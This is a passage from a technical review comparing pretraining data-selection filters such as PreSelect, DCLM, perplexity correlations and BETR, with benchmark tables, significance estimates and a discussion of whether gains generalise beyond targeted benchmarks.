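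The filters also select documents of different lengths. Documents average about 3,500 characters in the pool, 2,500 in DCLM's selection, 4,000 in PreSelect's and 5,100 in FineWeb-Edu's. DCLM's selection therefore contains about twice as many documents as FineWeb-Edu's for the same number of tokens. For a fair comparison, each filter should keep a fixed share of tokens rather than of documents, as *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* does.

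Classifiers can unintentionally learn to judge texts by length. OpenOrca's texts are shorter than ordinary web pages, and Nait Saada and colleagues found that a classifier trained on it rated short texts as higher quality. Changing the lengths of the good examples did not fix this, but matching the lengths of the pool examples to those of the good examples did. PreSelect's average text length is close to the pool's, which suggests that any such bias is mild.

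### Reading the documents

Lists of words and websites don't show most of the selected text. The 15 largest sites hold less than 8 per cent of PreSelect's text, so a developer also has to read documents. *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) chooses them efficiently. It ranks the same documents with two classifiers, calculates how closely the rankings agree, and examines the 20 documents that rise most and the 20 that fall most from one ranking to the other. These documents can show whether a classifier responds to grammar, content or stray symbols.

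For PreSelect, it would be most useful to compare the classifier's decisions with the original scores on documents outside its training set. Pages that score 1 but that the classifier rejects would show what the word features miss, and low-scoring pages that it accepts would show which words cause errors.

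## Testing whether the targeted capability improves

Inspecting the data a filter selects can expose faults, but only training a model on that data can show whether the model learns more from it. In their developers' training tests, PreSelect beat random selection and every rival filter on average, while perplexity correlations helped when the pool was raw web text but not when rules had already cleaned it.

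### What a fair comparison needs

The models should differ only in their training text, which should exclude the documents used to build the filter. Thrush and colleagues tuned the training recipe on the random baseline and then used the same recipe for every filter, so the settings favoured the baseline. Researchers should also choose the benchmarks before seeing any scores.

The comparison also needs a random baseline and at least one strong rival filter that keeps the same share of the pool. Shum and colleagues sampled their pool from more than 20 trillion tokens of Common Crawl text that the DCLM team had already cleaned with rules and deduplicated. Their random baseline therefore has only this cleaning and deduplication, and any gain over it is what PreSelect adds.

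Scores vary by chance, so each method needs several runs. Kim and colleagues drew three random selections from the same pool and trained a model on each. The models' average scores on seven targeted benchmarks had a standard deviation of up to 0.56 points, about the same as when only the training seed changed. If two models' scores vary independently, each with a standard deviation of 0.56, the gap between them has a standard deviation of √(0.56² + 0.56²), or about 0.8 points.

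Meng, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *AutoData*, trained each method with three seeds and used a paired t-test. This test takes the gap between two methods for each seed and calculates

t = d / (s / √n),

where d is the average gap, s is the standard deviation of the gaps and n is the number of seeds. With three seeds, t has to exceed 4.30 for significance at the usual 5 per cent level. The average gap must then be about 2.5 times s, which comes to 2 points if s is 0.8. Researchers who train each model once cannot calculate s at all.

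The benchmarks also have to be easy enough for the models. Guessing on four-option questions gives a score of 25 per cent, so a score of 26 per cent carries almost no information. The DCLM team's main measure, called CORE, allows for this by averaging "centred" accuracy over 22 tests:

centred accuracy = (accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance).

On four-option questions, an accuracy of 26 per cent becomes 0.013 and an accuracy of 48 per cent becomes 0.31.

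### The rivals worth beating

The DCLM team compared many kinds of filter under one recipe, and a small one won. According to Thrush and colleagues, the fastText classifier with instructions and Reddit answers as its positive examples beat all the methods that relied on larger models. *Data selection by perplexity* was the nearest of the simpler options: *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (2025), which proposes a faster substitute for perplexity filtering, describes perplexity filtering as comparable to fastText in that comparison. It also lists the methods that perplexity filtering beat or matched:

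- hand-written rules;
- AskLLM, which asks a language model whether a document is useful for training;
- a classifier that works from numerical summaries of meaning;
- PageRank, which scores pages by the links that point to them;
- SemDedup, which removes documents with nearly the same meaning as others.

Beating only random selection or one of the weaker methods is therefore weak evidence for a new filter. The more informative comparison is with DCLM's classifier, which Shum and colleagues included at every model size on their main pool.

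### PreSelect's scores

The most complete comparison used models with one billion parameters. Shum and colleagues applied every filter to the same pool of 300 billion tokens and trained each model on 30 billion. They used the released classifiers for DCLM and FineWeb-Edu. They also trained one model on the whole pool.

The main average covers seven tests: ARC Easy and SciQ (school science), ARC-Challenge, MMLU, LAMBADA, RACE (reading comprehension from English exams) and Big-Bench Hard (difficult reasoning tasks). The two parts of RACE count separately. A wider average covers fifteen tests. The models were too weak to solve benchmark problems in mathematics or code, so the researchers measured loss in bits per character on mathematics papers and GitHub code.

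| Training text | Seven tests | Fifteen tests | Loss on mathematics | Loss on code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 28.1 | 37.2 | 1.023 | 0.901 |
| Perplexity correlations, whole websites | 28.6 | 37.1 | 0.980 | 0.919 |
| Perplexity filter | 29.1 | 37.5 | 0.957 | 0.853 |
| Perplexity correlations, classifier on pages | 29.3 | – | 0.982 | 0.833 |
| FineWeb-Edu | 31.1 | 38.7 | 0.906 | 0.816 |
| DCLM | 31.2 | 38.8 | 0.857 | 0.773 |
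| PreSelect | 33.4 | 40.3 | 0.830 | 0.744 |
| Random, all 300 billion tokens | 31.3 | – | 0.892 | 0.804 |

PreSelect has the best result in every column. Running all the filters at every size would have taken too much compute, so at the other sizes the researchers compared PreSelect only with DCLM and random selection. The scores below are averages over the seven tests.

| Model and training tokens | Share of pool kept | Random | DCLM | PreSelect |
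|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 million parameters, 8 billion tokens | 10% | 24.2 | 25.7 | 27.0 |
| 1 billion parameters, 30 billion tokens | 10% | 28.1 | 31.2 | 33.4 |
| 1 billion parameters, 90 billion tokens | 30% | – | 32.6 | 34.0 |
| 3 billion parameters, 100 billion tokens | 10% | 34.7 | 37.8 | 39.5 |

PreSelect leads DCLM by 1.3 to 2.2 points in each row. DCLM also beats random selection in every row, so PreSelect's margin over DCLM better indicates what a developer would gain by switching filters than its margin over random selection does.

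### Where the gain comes from

At a billion parameters, PreSelect's gain over random selection is 5.3 points on the seven tests in the main average but 3.1 on all fifteen. The difference comes from seven tests outside the main average: HellaSwag, PIQA (physical common sense), SIQA (social situations), OpenBookQA (elementary science), MultiRC (reading), RTE (whether one sentence follows from another) and WinoGrande (what a pronoun refers to). On these, its average gain was only 0.5 points, and 0.2 with 3 billion parameters.

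The main average itself mixes tests that the models could partly do with tests on which they were guessing.

| Test | Chance | Random, 30 billion tokens | PreSelect, 30 billion tokens | Random, 300 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC Easy | 25 | 39.2 | 48.0 | 42.2 |
| Big-Bench Hard | – | 7.8 | 16.2 | 12.8 |
| SciQ | 25 | 64.8 | 71.5 | 70.9 |
| RACE | 25 | 21.9 | 27.7 | 22.3 |
| LAMBADA | 0 | 19.0 | 23.5 | 27.6 |
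| ARC-Challenge | 25 | 24.4 | 26.8 | 27.8 |
| MMLU | 25 | 26.0 | 26.0 | 24.5 |

MMLU scores stay at chance whatever the training text, and PreSelect reached only 26.2 even with 3 billion parameters. On RACE, PreSelect moved the score from just below chance to just above it, possibly because the model tends to pick a different option. The random baseline scored within 4 points of chance on seven of the fifteen tests. On MultiRC, every model scored exactly 57.2 at both 1 billion and 3 billion parameters, which suggests that they all gave the same answer to every question.

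The gains on ARC Easy, Big-Bench Hard, SciQ and LAMBADA are harder to dismiss. They range from 4.5 to 8.8 points at 1 billion parameters and from 2.9 to 10.0 at 3 billion. Scores on HellaSwag and PIQA are also well above chance, but PreSelect scored 1.1 and 1.5 points below random selection on them in the smaller model. Every filter in the comparison scored below random selection on PIQA.

The lead over DCLM is also uneven. At 3 billion parameters, it is 1.7 points on the seven tests but only 0.8 on the fifteen, and without ARC Easy the latter would be 0.4. DCLM did better by 2.2 points on OpenBookQA and by 1.5 on the harder part of RACE.

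### Did the tests measure the target?

PreSelect's target is the average of the 12 benchmarks used to rank its panel of models. Three of them, ARC-Challenge, HellaSwag and MMLU, are also among the 15 tests. This overlap doesn't appear to have inflated the results, although a filter may favour text that suits the benchmarks behind it. PreSelect's average gain over random selection was smaller on the three shared tests than on the other 12. The gains were 0.4 and 3.7 points respectively at a billion parameters, and 1.9 and 2.8 points at 3 billion.

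More seriously, Shum and colleagues left most of the target untested. Seven of the 12 ranking benchmarks concern mathematics or code, and they could measure only loss for those subjects. They did not test the two factual-question benchmarks, NaturalQuestions and TriviaQA. The evidence that PreSelect improves its own target is therefore the losses plus results on three benchmarks, two of them near chance for the billion-parameter model.

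At a billion parameters, PreSelect lowered the loss on mathematics by 19 per cent and on code by 17 per cent compared with random selection, and it also beat the model trained on ten times as many random tokens. These large reductions are promising because loss on code and mathematics papers tracks benchmark scores across existing models. But a model can also get better at predicting formulas and code by training on more pages that contain them, without learning to solve problems. Shum and colleagues would need larger models or easier problems to check whether the lower loss brings more correct answers.

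### The tenfold saving

Shum and colleagues conclude that PreSelect cuts the compute needed for training by a factor of ten, because a model trained on 30 billion selected tokens averaged 33.4, while one trained on all 300 billion averaged 31.3. This is a stronger result than beating an equal-sized random sample, because the larger run included every document that PreSelect kept.

The saving does not hold for every ability. The model trained on all the text scored 27.6 on LAMBADA and 27.8 on ARC-Challenge, while PreSelect scored 23.5 and 26.8. PreSelect's model trained on 90 billion tokens roughly caught up, scoring 27.0 and 27.5 with a little under a third as many tokens as the model trained on all the text. The remaining differences are small enough to be noise.

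The random baseline's LAMBADA score rose by 8.6 points when it trained on ten times as much text. The amount and variety of text may matter more for predicting the last word of a passage than for school science. A developer who quotes the tenfold figure should therefore say which average it refers to. Against DCLM, the saving in tokens is about threefold, since DCLM with 90 billion tokens averaged 32.6, still below PreSelect with 30 billion.

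### The runs on C4

In a separate experiment, Shum and colleagues selected 25 billion tokens from C4, a pool of about 198 billion, and trained models with a different architecture, Pythia. They compared their method with four others. DsDm and MATES directly estimate the effect of training data. QuRating trains a model on a language model's judgements of which of two texts is better, for example in writing style or expertise. DSIR samples text so that its words and phrases match a chosen target. The scores are averages over eight tests.

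| Method | 410 million parameters | 1 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| DSIR | 42.5 | 44.6 |
| Random | 42.7 | 44.7 |
| DsDm | 43.4 | 45.2 |
| QuRating | 43.5 | 45.2 |
| MATES | 44.0 | 45.8 |
| PreSelect | 44.9 | 46.8 |

Shum and colleagues trained only the PreSelect models and took all the other results, including the random baseline, from the MATES paper. They used the same training software and tried to match the other settings, but any remaining difference would have skewed the comparison for or against PreSelect. Training their own random baseline would have exposed such a difference, because its score should have matched the published one.

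ARC Easy again accounts for most of the difference, about two-thirds of PreSelect's lead over MATES in the billion-parameter model. PreSelect scored 50.4 on it and MATES scored 44.9. PreSelect scored lower than MATES on HellaSwag and PIQA.

### How much could be chance

Shum and colleagues give a single score for each model, with no error bars. The results of Kim and colleagues offer a rough yardstick, because they also averaged a handful of benchmarks on models of about the same size, although the benchmarks and training set-up were different. With a standard deviation of 0.8 points for the gap between two runs, the gaps at a billion parameters compare as follows:

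| Comparison | Gap on seven tests | Gap on fifteen tests |
|---|---|---|
| PreSelect and random | 5.3 (almost 7 standard deviations) | 3.1 (almost 4) |
| PreSelect and DCLM | 2.2 (almost 3) | 1.5 (about 2) |

The gain over random selection is therefore unlikely to be due to chance. PreSelect's lead over DCLM is less certain, because at 3 billion parameters it is only one standard deviation on the fifteen tests. However, PreSelect was ahead at all three sizes, which would happen only one time in eight if the two filters were equally good and the runs independent. Training the PreSelect and DCLM models with three seeds each at one size would be a simple way to settle the question.

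### Perplexity correlations, from small models to preregistered tests

Thrush and colleagues first tested their method on models of 160 million parameters. Each method they compared selected 3.2 billion tokens from a sample of the multilingual RedPajama V2. They used eight benchmarks on which a model this small can beat chance: ARC Easy, PIQA, SciQ, LAMBADA, and LAMBADA's translations into German, Spanish, French and Italian. They ranked the methods on each benchmark, using the perplexity-correlation model that targeted it, and averaged the ranks, so a lower number is better.

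| Method | Average rank |
|---|---|
| DCLM classifier, with a language filter matched to the benchmark | 1.375 |
| Perplexity correlations | 1.75 |
| DCLM classifier alone | 3.25 |
| DCLM classifier, English pages only | 3.75 |
| Random | 3.75 |
| Language filter alone | 4.0 |
| DSIR | 4.5 |

The method came close to the best without anyone specifying which language to select. But half of the benchmarks were in languages other than English, which put DCLM's usual English-only version at a disadvantage. When the researchers matched the language by hand, DCLM's classifier did slightly better than the method. Average ranks also don't show the size of the differences, so a method can improve its rank through tiny gains.

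The researchers repeated the comparison with random selection on models with 410 million parameters, trained on 8.2 billion tokens. They reused their original 3.2 billion selected tokens about two and a half times, while the random baseline could draw on 8.2 billion different tokens. Repeating data usually harms a model, but selecting data by perplexity correlations still beat random selection on seven of the eight benchmarks.

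Many data-selection methods look good in early trials and then fail elsewhere, so the researchers preregistered a larger test. They described the experiment in the first version of their paper, before training any model on the new data, which committed them to publishing the result even if it was bad. The target was CORE, DCLM's set of 22 tests. The largest model had 1.4 billion parameters and trained on 28.8 billion tokens. The researchers departed from their plan by starting from a smaller sample of text and using their own training and testing code. The DCLM team had advised them to use their own code because DCLM's software was hard to run outside that team's systems. Their scores are therefore not comparable with DCLM's published ones, but the comparisons within the experiment are unaffected.

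The classifier trained on perplexity correlations beat DCLM's classifier when it replaced the entire cleaning process and selected directly from raw web text, and the margin generally grew with model size. The method also brought large gains on the non-English versions of LAMBADA. When it replaced only the last step, after rule-based filtering and duplicate removal, it brought no benefit and scored close to DCLM's classifier.

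The raw-pool result is less relevant to practice than its size suggests. DCLM's classifier was meant to be used with the rules, and few developers would skip rules that take so little compute. A more useful experiment would compare the correlation filter on raw text with the full DCLM process, using the same token budget for both.

### Why only one method helped on cleaned text

On cleaned text, PreSelect gained 5.3 points and perplexity correlations gained nothing. The two teams probably started from the same text, since both describe DCLM's pool after rule-based filtering and deduplication. Each team gives its own explanation for the difference.

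Thrush and colleagues point to the narrow range of gamma in the cleaned pool. Shum and colleagues blame the method, because using a mixed panel of models adds noise, and so does labeling whole websites.

Shum and colleagues also ran perplexity correlations on the cleaned pool. Selecting whole websites scored 0.5 points higher than random selection on the seven tests and 0.1 lower on the fifteen. The HellaSwag score fell from 40.0 to 36.3, which they attribute to losing variety when most websites were dropped. Selecting pages with a classifier gained 1.2 points on the seven tests. Given the likely noise, these figures fit the finding by Thrush and colleagues that the method does little on cleaned text. The disagreement is therefore about why PreSelect succeeds where a closely related method fails.

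The website labels are unlikely to be the whole explanation. In the preregistered experiments, Thrush and colleagues also calculated correlations for single pages and still saw no benefit on the cleaned pool. Other possible causes are the panel, the formula, the target benchmarks and differences in how the teams ran their tests.

One such difference is how much room each experiment left for any filter to help. DCLM's classifier beat random selection by 3.1 points in the runs by Shum and colleagues, but in those by Thrush and colleagues it scored close to a method that brought no benefit. Thrush and colleagues tested on a cleaned pool, which may have made their test less sensitive to improvements.

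The retention rate could explain this. Shum and colleagues kept a tenth of their pool. Thrush and colleagues lacked the disk space for the 1.64 trillion raw tokens they had intended to use, so they worked from a tenth of that, 164 billion, and their largest model trained on 18 per cent of this raw sample. DCLM's rules and duplicate removal leave only about a twelfth of raw text, so cleaning would have reduced the same sample to roughly 14 billion tokens, half of what that model needed. Thrush and colleagues presumably took a larger sample for the cleaned pool, but its size is unclear, so it is also unclear how strict the filter could be. A filter that has to keep most of its pool will perform much like random selection, however good its scores are.

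A joint experiment could separate these explanations. Researchers would use four methods (random selection, DCLM, PreSelect and single-page perplexity correlations) to each keep 10 per cent of the tokens in the same cleaned pool, then train models with three seeds per method. Adding a version of perplexity correlations that uses PreSelect's six Llama models would show whether the choice of comparison models makes the difference, and would bring the total to 15 trained models. Thrush and colleagues have released their method as a public software package, and hkust-nlp's *PreSelect* (2025) page on Hugging Face provides the trained classifier and a selected dataset.

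### Outside evidence

A limited search found no independent rerun of PreSelect from 2025 or 2026. The only outside test it found of perplexity correlations was by Shum and colleagues, who were presenting a rival method. Several newer papers compare filters on similar terms but include neither method.

*Target-Oriented Pretraining Data Selection via Neuron-Activated Graph* (2026) cites both but doesn't test either. It does test one of PreSelect's rivals, FineWeb-Edu's classifier, using models of 1.2 billion parameters. Each was trained on 30 billion tokens from a 150-billion-token sample of RefinedWeb, a cleaned web dataset. Selecting data with the classifier gave an average score of 47.4 on six benchmarks, compared with 44.9 for random selection. This 2.5-point gain is close to the 3.0 points that Shum and colleagues measured for the same classifier, so their set-up doesn't seem to have put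 it at an unfair disadvantage. *Joint Selection for Large-Scale Pre-Training Data via Policy Gradient-based Mask Learning* (Fan, Xian and colleagues, 2026) also compares FineWeb-Edu and a DCLM-style selection, but doesn't include PreSelect.

Meng and colleagues found that even a strong filter can fail when the pool is already good. Their pool was ClimbMix, a 400-billion-token dataset that Nvidia built by grouping web documents, scoring them with a model and adjusting the share of each group. They retrained DCLM's classifier with ClimbMix text as the negative examples and used it to keep 2.6 per cent of the documents. Across three seeds, 1.3-billion-parameter models trained on the filtered documents averaged 0.247 on CORE, compared with 0.261 for models trained on a random selection. The standard deviations were 0.002 and 0.006, so the difference is larger than the usual variation between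 seeds.

That result resembles the failure of perplexity correlations on cleaned text, but ClimbMix had been through much heavier selection than the pool PreSelect used. The comparison may also have disadvantaged DCLM's classifier, because Meng and colleagues gave each method the same number of documents rather than the same number of tokens. In the selections that Shum and colleagues examined, DCLM favoured short pages, which would leave it with less text. Still, a developer with a carefully selected pool can't assume that PreSelect's 5.3 points will carry over, and needs to measure any gain against a random sample from that pool.

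## Testing whether the gain extends beyond the chosen benchmarks

A filter can beat random selection on its target benchmarks without improving the model at other tasks, and can even make it worse at them. This can happen without any test questions leaking into the training text. Suppose a developer uses a school science quiz only to decide which kinds of text to keep. The filter keeps pages that explain magnets and photosynthesis and discards recipes, dialogue and match reports. The trained model answers new science questions better because it saw more science in training, but it may predict conversations worse because it saw fewer of them.

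The clearest measurements of this effect come from two filters that match documents to benchmark questions instead of comparing models. One matches by meaning and the other by vocabulary.

### Matching documents to benchmark questions

Benchmark-targeted ranking (BETR), which Apple researchers introduced in *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks*, keeps the web pages that most resemble benchmark questions. It has three steps:

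1. Run an embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. BETR embeds more than 14,000 benchmark examples, each with its answer, and 10 million documents from the pool, less than 0.1 per cent of the total.
2. For each benchmark example, rank the 10 million documents by similarity. A document's score is the best rank it gets from any example.
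3. Train a fastText classifier to separate the top 10 per cent of these documents from the rest, run it over the whole pool and keep the top-scoring 10 per cent of tokens.

A page about rust might rank 40th for one chemistry question and three millionth for most others, and it would still score well because only its best rank counts. A document had to be among the 200 nearest to at least one example to reach the top 10 per cent. When the researchers instead scored documents by their average closeness to all examples, the trained model's average score fell from 62.2 to 58.2.

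The selected pages are not copies of the questions. Even the top-ranked documents had a similarity of only about 0.5 to their nearest example, where 1 is a perfect match. The researchers also matched documents to the benchmarks' training questions, which are separate from the test questions, and removed passages that shared word sequences with the tests. These precautions made little difference. The average score was 62.3 with both, 62.4 when they matched documents to the test questions instead, and 62.5 when they left the overlapping passages in. The gain therefore came from the kind of text that BETR selected.

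### Aiming at one benchmark

The researchers built ten versions of the filter, each aimed at a different benchmark. For each version, they trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 140 billion tokens and tested it on all ten benchmarks, which they call the core set. The table gives each model's score on its target benchmark and its average score over the core set.

| Target | Target score, no filter | Target score, filter aimed at it | Core average |
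|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 33.7 | 48.8 | 58.7 |
| ARC Easy | 72.3 | 81.1 | 58.1 |
| ARC-Challenge | 39.0 | 51.4 | 58.1 |
| SciQ | 94.0 | 95.9 | 57.5 |
| MMLU | 27.4 | 53.0 | 56.9 |
| No filter | – | – | 56.0 |
| WinoGrande | 68.4 | 72.2 | 54.6 |
| HellaSwag | 56.1 | 61.5 | 54.1 |
| WebQuestions (short factual questions) | 19.8 | 27.6 | 53.8 |
| PIQA | 78.2 | 82.6 | 53.5 |
| LAMBADA | 71.2 | 75.5 | 52.1 |

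A developer who checked only the target benchmark would call all ten filters successful, but five of them lowered the core average. The filter aimed at LAMBADA did the most damage. It raised the LAMBADA score by 4.3 points but cut ARC Easy from 72.3 to 63.7 and TriviaQA from 33.7 to 25.5. Conversely, the filter aimed at SciQ cut the LAMBADA score from 71.2 to 57.9.

Scores on related benchmarks rose together. Filters targeting ARC Easy also raised scores on ARC-Challenge, SciQ and MMLU, and targeting WinoGrande raised LAMBADA scores slightly more than targeting LAMBADA did. A developer therefore learns little about whether a science filter has a wider benefit by testing it on a second science quiz.

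### Aiming at ten benchmarks, or at 39

Targeting all ten core benchmarks at once avoided these trade-offs within the core set. The average rose to 62.3, and the model ranked in the top four of the eleven targeted models on every test. To check performance outside the core set, the researchers used 39 other benchmarks from DCLM's evaluation suite. Fifteen test arithmetic, logic and other symbolic problems, and the rest cover common sense, reading comprehension, language understanding and knowledge of the world.

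They also built a version of BETR aimed at these 39 tests. They trained 7-billion-parameter models on 1.4 trillion tokens from each of two pools: the DCLM team's pool and Nemotron-CC, an Nvidia pool that includes 1.9 trillion tokens of machine-rephrased text.

| Selection | Core, DCLM's pool | 39 others, DCLM's pool | Core, Nemotron-CC | 39 others, Nemotron-CC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 63.3 | 44.2 | 64.9 | 45.0 |
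| Nvidia's own high-quality subset | – | – | 65.7 | 47.7 |
| DCLM classifier | 64.8 | 46.3 | 65.9 | 50.4 |
| BETR aimed at the 39 | 65.0 | 46.4 | 66.6 | 50.6 |
| BETR aimed at the core ten | 66.5 | 44.2 | 67.5 | 48.5 |

BETR aimed at the core ten tests ranked first on them in both pools and third on the other 39. On those 39, it gained nothing over unfiltered text in DCLM's pool but 3.5 points in Nemotron-CC, where DCLM's classifier gained 5.4.

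Much of the loss in DCLM's pool came from the symbolic tests. The model trained on data filtered for the ten core benchmarks scored 20.8 on these tests, against 22.5 with no filter and 23.4 with DCLM's classifier. It did slightly better than the unfiltered model on the other four groups of tests. None of the ten core benchmarks is devoted to arithmetic or logic, though MMLU contains some mathematics, so little in the target would have led the filter to keep text that teaches these skills.

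On the core set, the version of BETR aimed at the 39 tests leads DCLM by 0.2 points. This is a tie, since training one model ten times with different random seeds gave the core average a standard deviation of 0.24. DCLM also has an advantage on the 39 tests, because they come from the suite its developers used to compare filters. These tests are held out for the core version of BETR, but not fully for DCLM.

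### How much variety helps

Targeting the 39 benchmarks gave good results on the ten that the filter never used. To find out how many targets this takes, the researchers added the 39 benchmarks in two random orders. In both orders and both pools, the core average stayed roughly flat between one and five target benchmarks, then rose steadily as they added more.

The format of the target may matter as well as its variety. The researchers also aimed BETR at collections of text instead of benchmarks, using the smaller training budget of 140 billion tokens. The core average was 52.3 when the target was GitHub code and 55.9 when it was Wikipedia, compared with 56.0 for no filter and 60.9 for the 39 benchmarks. But it reached 60.4 with a set of mathematics questions alone and 60.2 with DCLM's mix of instructions and Reddit answers, both of which consist largely of questions with answers.

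The way a developer combines the targets also matters. *Target-Oriented Pretraining Data Selection via Neuron-Activated Graph* tested BETR in the same experiments as FineWeb-Edu's classifier. Models trained on text that BETR chose for one benchmark, then tested on that benchmark, averaged 48.8 across six benchmarks, against 44.9 for random text. When the researchers merged equal shares of text chosen for each benchmark, the average fell to 44.4. The paper's own method, which looks for documents that activate the same neurons in an existing model as the target examples do, scored 48.5 with the same kind of mixture. This comparison is weak evidence against BETR itself because the developers of a rival method ran it, but it shows that adding targets does not guarantee a broad gain.

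Good filters can select very different documents. The version of BETR aimed at the 39 tests and DCLM's classifier had almost the same scores but shared only 32 per cent of their selected documents. The two versions of BETR shared 47 per cent and produced models with clearly different strengths. A developer therefore can't tell how broad a filter's gains are from its overlap with a trusted filter.

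### Matching vocabulary alone

The second filter uses only word counts, which makes the link between target and gain easy to measure. Kim and colleagues calculate the unigram cross-entropy of a benchmark, given a body of training text:

UCE = −Σ Q(w) · log₂ P(w), summed over all words w in the benchmark.

Q(w) is the word's share of the benchmark, and P(w) is its share of the training text. A word that makes up 1 in 4,096 words of the training text contributes 12 bits each time it occurs in the benchmark. If a filter doubles that share, each occurrence contributes 11 bits. The lower the total, the more closely the word frequencies of the training text match the benchmark's, regardless of word order. For each document, the filter calculates how removing it would change the total, then discards the documents whose removal lowers the total most.

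The target for selection was the pooled vocabulary of seven benchmarks: ARC Easy, ARC-Challenge, HellaSwag, SciQ, OpenBookQA, PIQA and SWAG, which asks what happens next in a described scene. Four other tests were not used in the selection: LAMBADA, CommonsenseQA, SocialIQA and BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage). The results below are for 1.34-billion-parameter models trained on DCLM's filtered dataset, averaged over three seeds.

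| Share of documents kept | UCE of the target (bits) | Seven targeted tests | Four untargeted tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 11.075 | 58.85 | 46.57 |
| 80% | 10.929 | 60.97 | 45.96 |
| 60% | 10.871 | 61.86 | 47.31 |
| 40% | 10.836 | 62.17 | 46.29 |
| 20% | 10.801 | 62.49 | 46.22 |

Accuracy on the targeted tests varies almost linearly with the vocabulary match (correlation −0.997), with a gain of about 14 points per bit. The untargeted average shows no trend. The line is fitted to only five data points, and the result was less tidy when the researchers filtered FineWeb-Edu, where the gain was about 8 points per bit and came mostly from discarding the first 20 per cent of documents.

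Leaked test questions do not explain most of the gain. Kim and colleagues removed every document that shared a sequence of 13 words with any of 12 benchmarks, then repeated the selection and retrained. The filter's lead over random selection on the targeted tests fell from 4.13 points to 3.40.

The flat untargeted average is weaker evidence than it looks. The models scored between 19 and 22 per cent on CommonsenseQA, where guessing gives 20, and their BoolQ scores varied widely from seed to seed. LAMBADA is the most informative of the four tests, and there the filter gained 3.7 points over random selection in these models. Averaging a gain on one untargeted test with scores on tests the models can't yet do can hide it.

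### Two filters that lost ground off target

Kim and colleagues gave the same seven targets to BETR and to DSIR, another word-matching method. These are the results for 3.33-billion-parameter models trained on text from DCLM's dataset, again averaged over three seeds.

| Selection | Seven targeted tests | Four untargeted tests | LAMBADA alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 62.95 | 48.75 | 65.78 |
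| DSIR | 63.01 | 46.23 | 56.14 |
| BETR | 65.53 | 43.65 | 46.61 |
| Word-count filter | 66.26 | 49.56 | 68.63 |

DSIR lost 2.5 points on the untargeted tests here, and between 1.5 and 2.8 points across the two datasets and two model sizes that Kim and colleagues tried. With five worked examples in each prompt, the loss on DCLM text grew to about four points. Part of the loss comes from DSIR's formula, which adds up a score for every word and word pair in a document. Most of these scores are negative, so the selection favours short texts, whereas LAMBADA tests whether a model can follow a long passage. When Kim and colleagues divided each document's total by its length, DSIR recovered much, but not all, of the loss on LAMBADA.

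BETR lost even more, 3.1 to 5.2 points on the untargeted average, again mostly on LAMBADA. In Apple's experiments, LAMBADA was one of the ten core targets, and BETR raised its score slightly when aimed at all ten. The same method can therefore improve or damage a skill, depending on whether the targets include a test of it.

Another experiment shows that one set of held-out tests may not be enough. Kim and colleagues targeted LAMBADA, BoolQ and SocialIQA with the word-count filter instead, and tested 3.33-billion-parameter models on both groups of tests. The figures are points gained over random selection from DCLM's dataset.

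| Filter aimed at | Change on the seven tests | Change on the three tests |
|---|---|---|
| The seven tests | +3.31 | +1.02 |
| The three tests | −1.68 | +1.20 |

The filter aimed at the seven tests seems to generalise, since it improves performance on the other three almost as much as a filter built for them. The filter aimed at the three tests harms performance on the other seven. The same pattern appeared on FineWeb-Edu. A developer who tries only one direction could conclude that this kind of filter is safe or that it is harmful, depending on the direction.

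### Goodhart's law

These results fit Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being reliable once people optimise for it. Apple's researchers cite it to explain why the core benchmarks, which cover knowledge, common sense and language, stopped indicating general ability once BETR had selected for them.

Gao (2021) gave the same warning in *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data*, which found that aggressive filtering of Common Crawl made a GPT-like model worse on a wide range of tasks. Gao suggested that optimising hard enough for a proxy harms the real objective. Gao's proxy was a quality score for documents, whereas BETR's is the benchmarks themselves.

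PreSelect relies on a longer chain of proxies. The average of 12 benchmarks stands in for ability, the ranking of six models stands in for that average, the order of the models' losses on a document stands in for its usefulness, and the document's vocabulary stands in for the order of the losses. Selection can go wrong at any step, and the error shows up in benchmark scores only if the benchmarks test the ability that has suffered.

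### What this means for filters that compare models

BETR and the word-count filter use the target directly in their scores. A filter that compares models uses benchmarks or target text only to choose, rank or train the models, so the losses measured above don't necessarily apply to it. Its risk of similar losses depends on how much the selected text changes when the target changes.

CoLoR-Filter is at high risk of producing gains that don't extend beyond the chosen benchmarks, because its fine-tuned model learns from the target text itself. A developer who fine-tunes that model on one kind of question should expect a trade-off like the one BETR showed with single benchmarks.

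Filters that use perplexity correlations across a varied panel of models may also produce gains that don't extend beyond the chosen benchmarks. Each model that Thrush and colleagues trained typically beat the others on its own target benchmark, as in Apple's ten single-target experiments. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* lists this method among those that researchers have tuned on only one or two tasks.

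PreSelect depends much less on its choice of benchmarks, because its six Llama models rank in nearly the same order on all of them. Its choice of models could still make its selection narrow. For example, if larger Llama models are consistently better than smaller ones at predicting encyclopedia articles and long stories, the filter will favour those texts whichever benchmark is the target.

### Does a broad average protect against narrowness?

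Defenders of benchmark-based filters can argue that averaging over many tests prevents overfitting to any one of them. Apple's results partly support this, since targeting ten benchmarks together worked much better than targeting any one of them, and targeting 39 gave a gain that carried over to ten new tests. But targeting the average of the core ten still did not preserve the symbolic skills those benchmarks left out.

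PreSelect uses 12 benchmarks, about as many as Apple's core set. They don't cover reading comprehension, social situations or predicting a word from a long passage. Based only on the benchmarks it includes, this set could have gaps like those in Apple's core set.

Averaging over benchmarks, however, protects against narrowness only if the benchmarks favour different documents. PreSelect's benchmarks favour nearly the same documents, so averaging over them gives almost no protection. If the gain is broad, something other than the averaging must explain it.

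The evidence for a broad gain is mixed. PreSelect gained more on tests outside its target list than on those inside it, the opposite of BETR's pattern. But it gained little on common-sense tests, and no one has compared it with DCLM on a wide set of symbolic or coding tests. Shum and colleagues dropped their mixed panels after trial runs. If they judged those runs on the same tests, the tests are not strictly held out.

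With a varied panel, or one chosen so that the benchmarks rank its models differently, the choice of target would matter more. A developer could then aim the filter, but the risk that BETR shows would return. The developer would need to choose the benchmarks for the average as carefully as the held-out tests.

### Choosing held-out tests and reading the result

These experiments suggest the following procedure for a developer who has built a filter:

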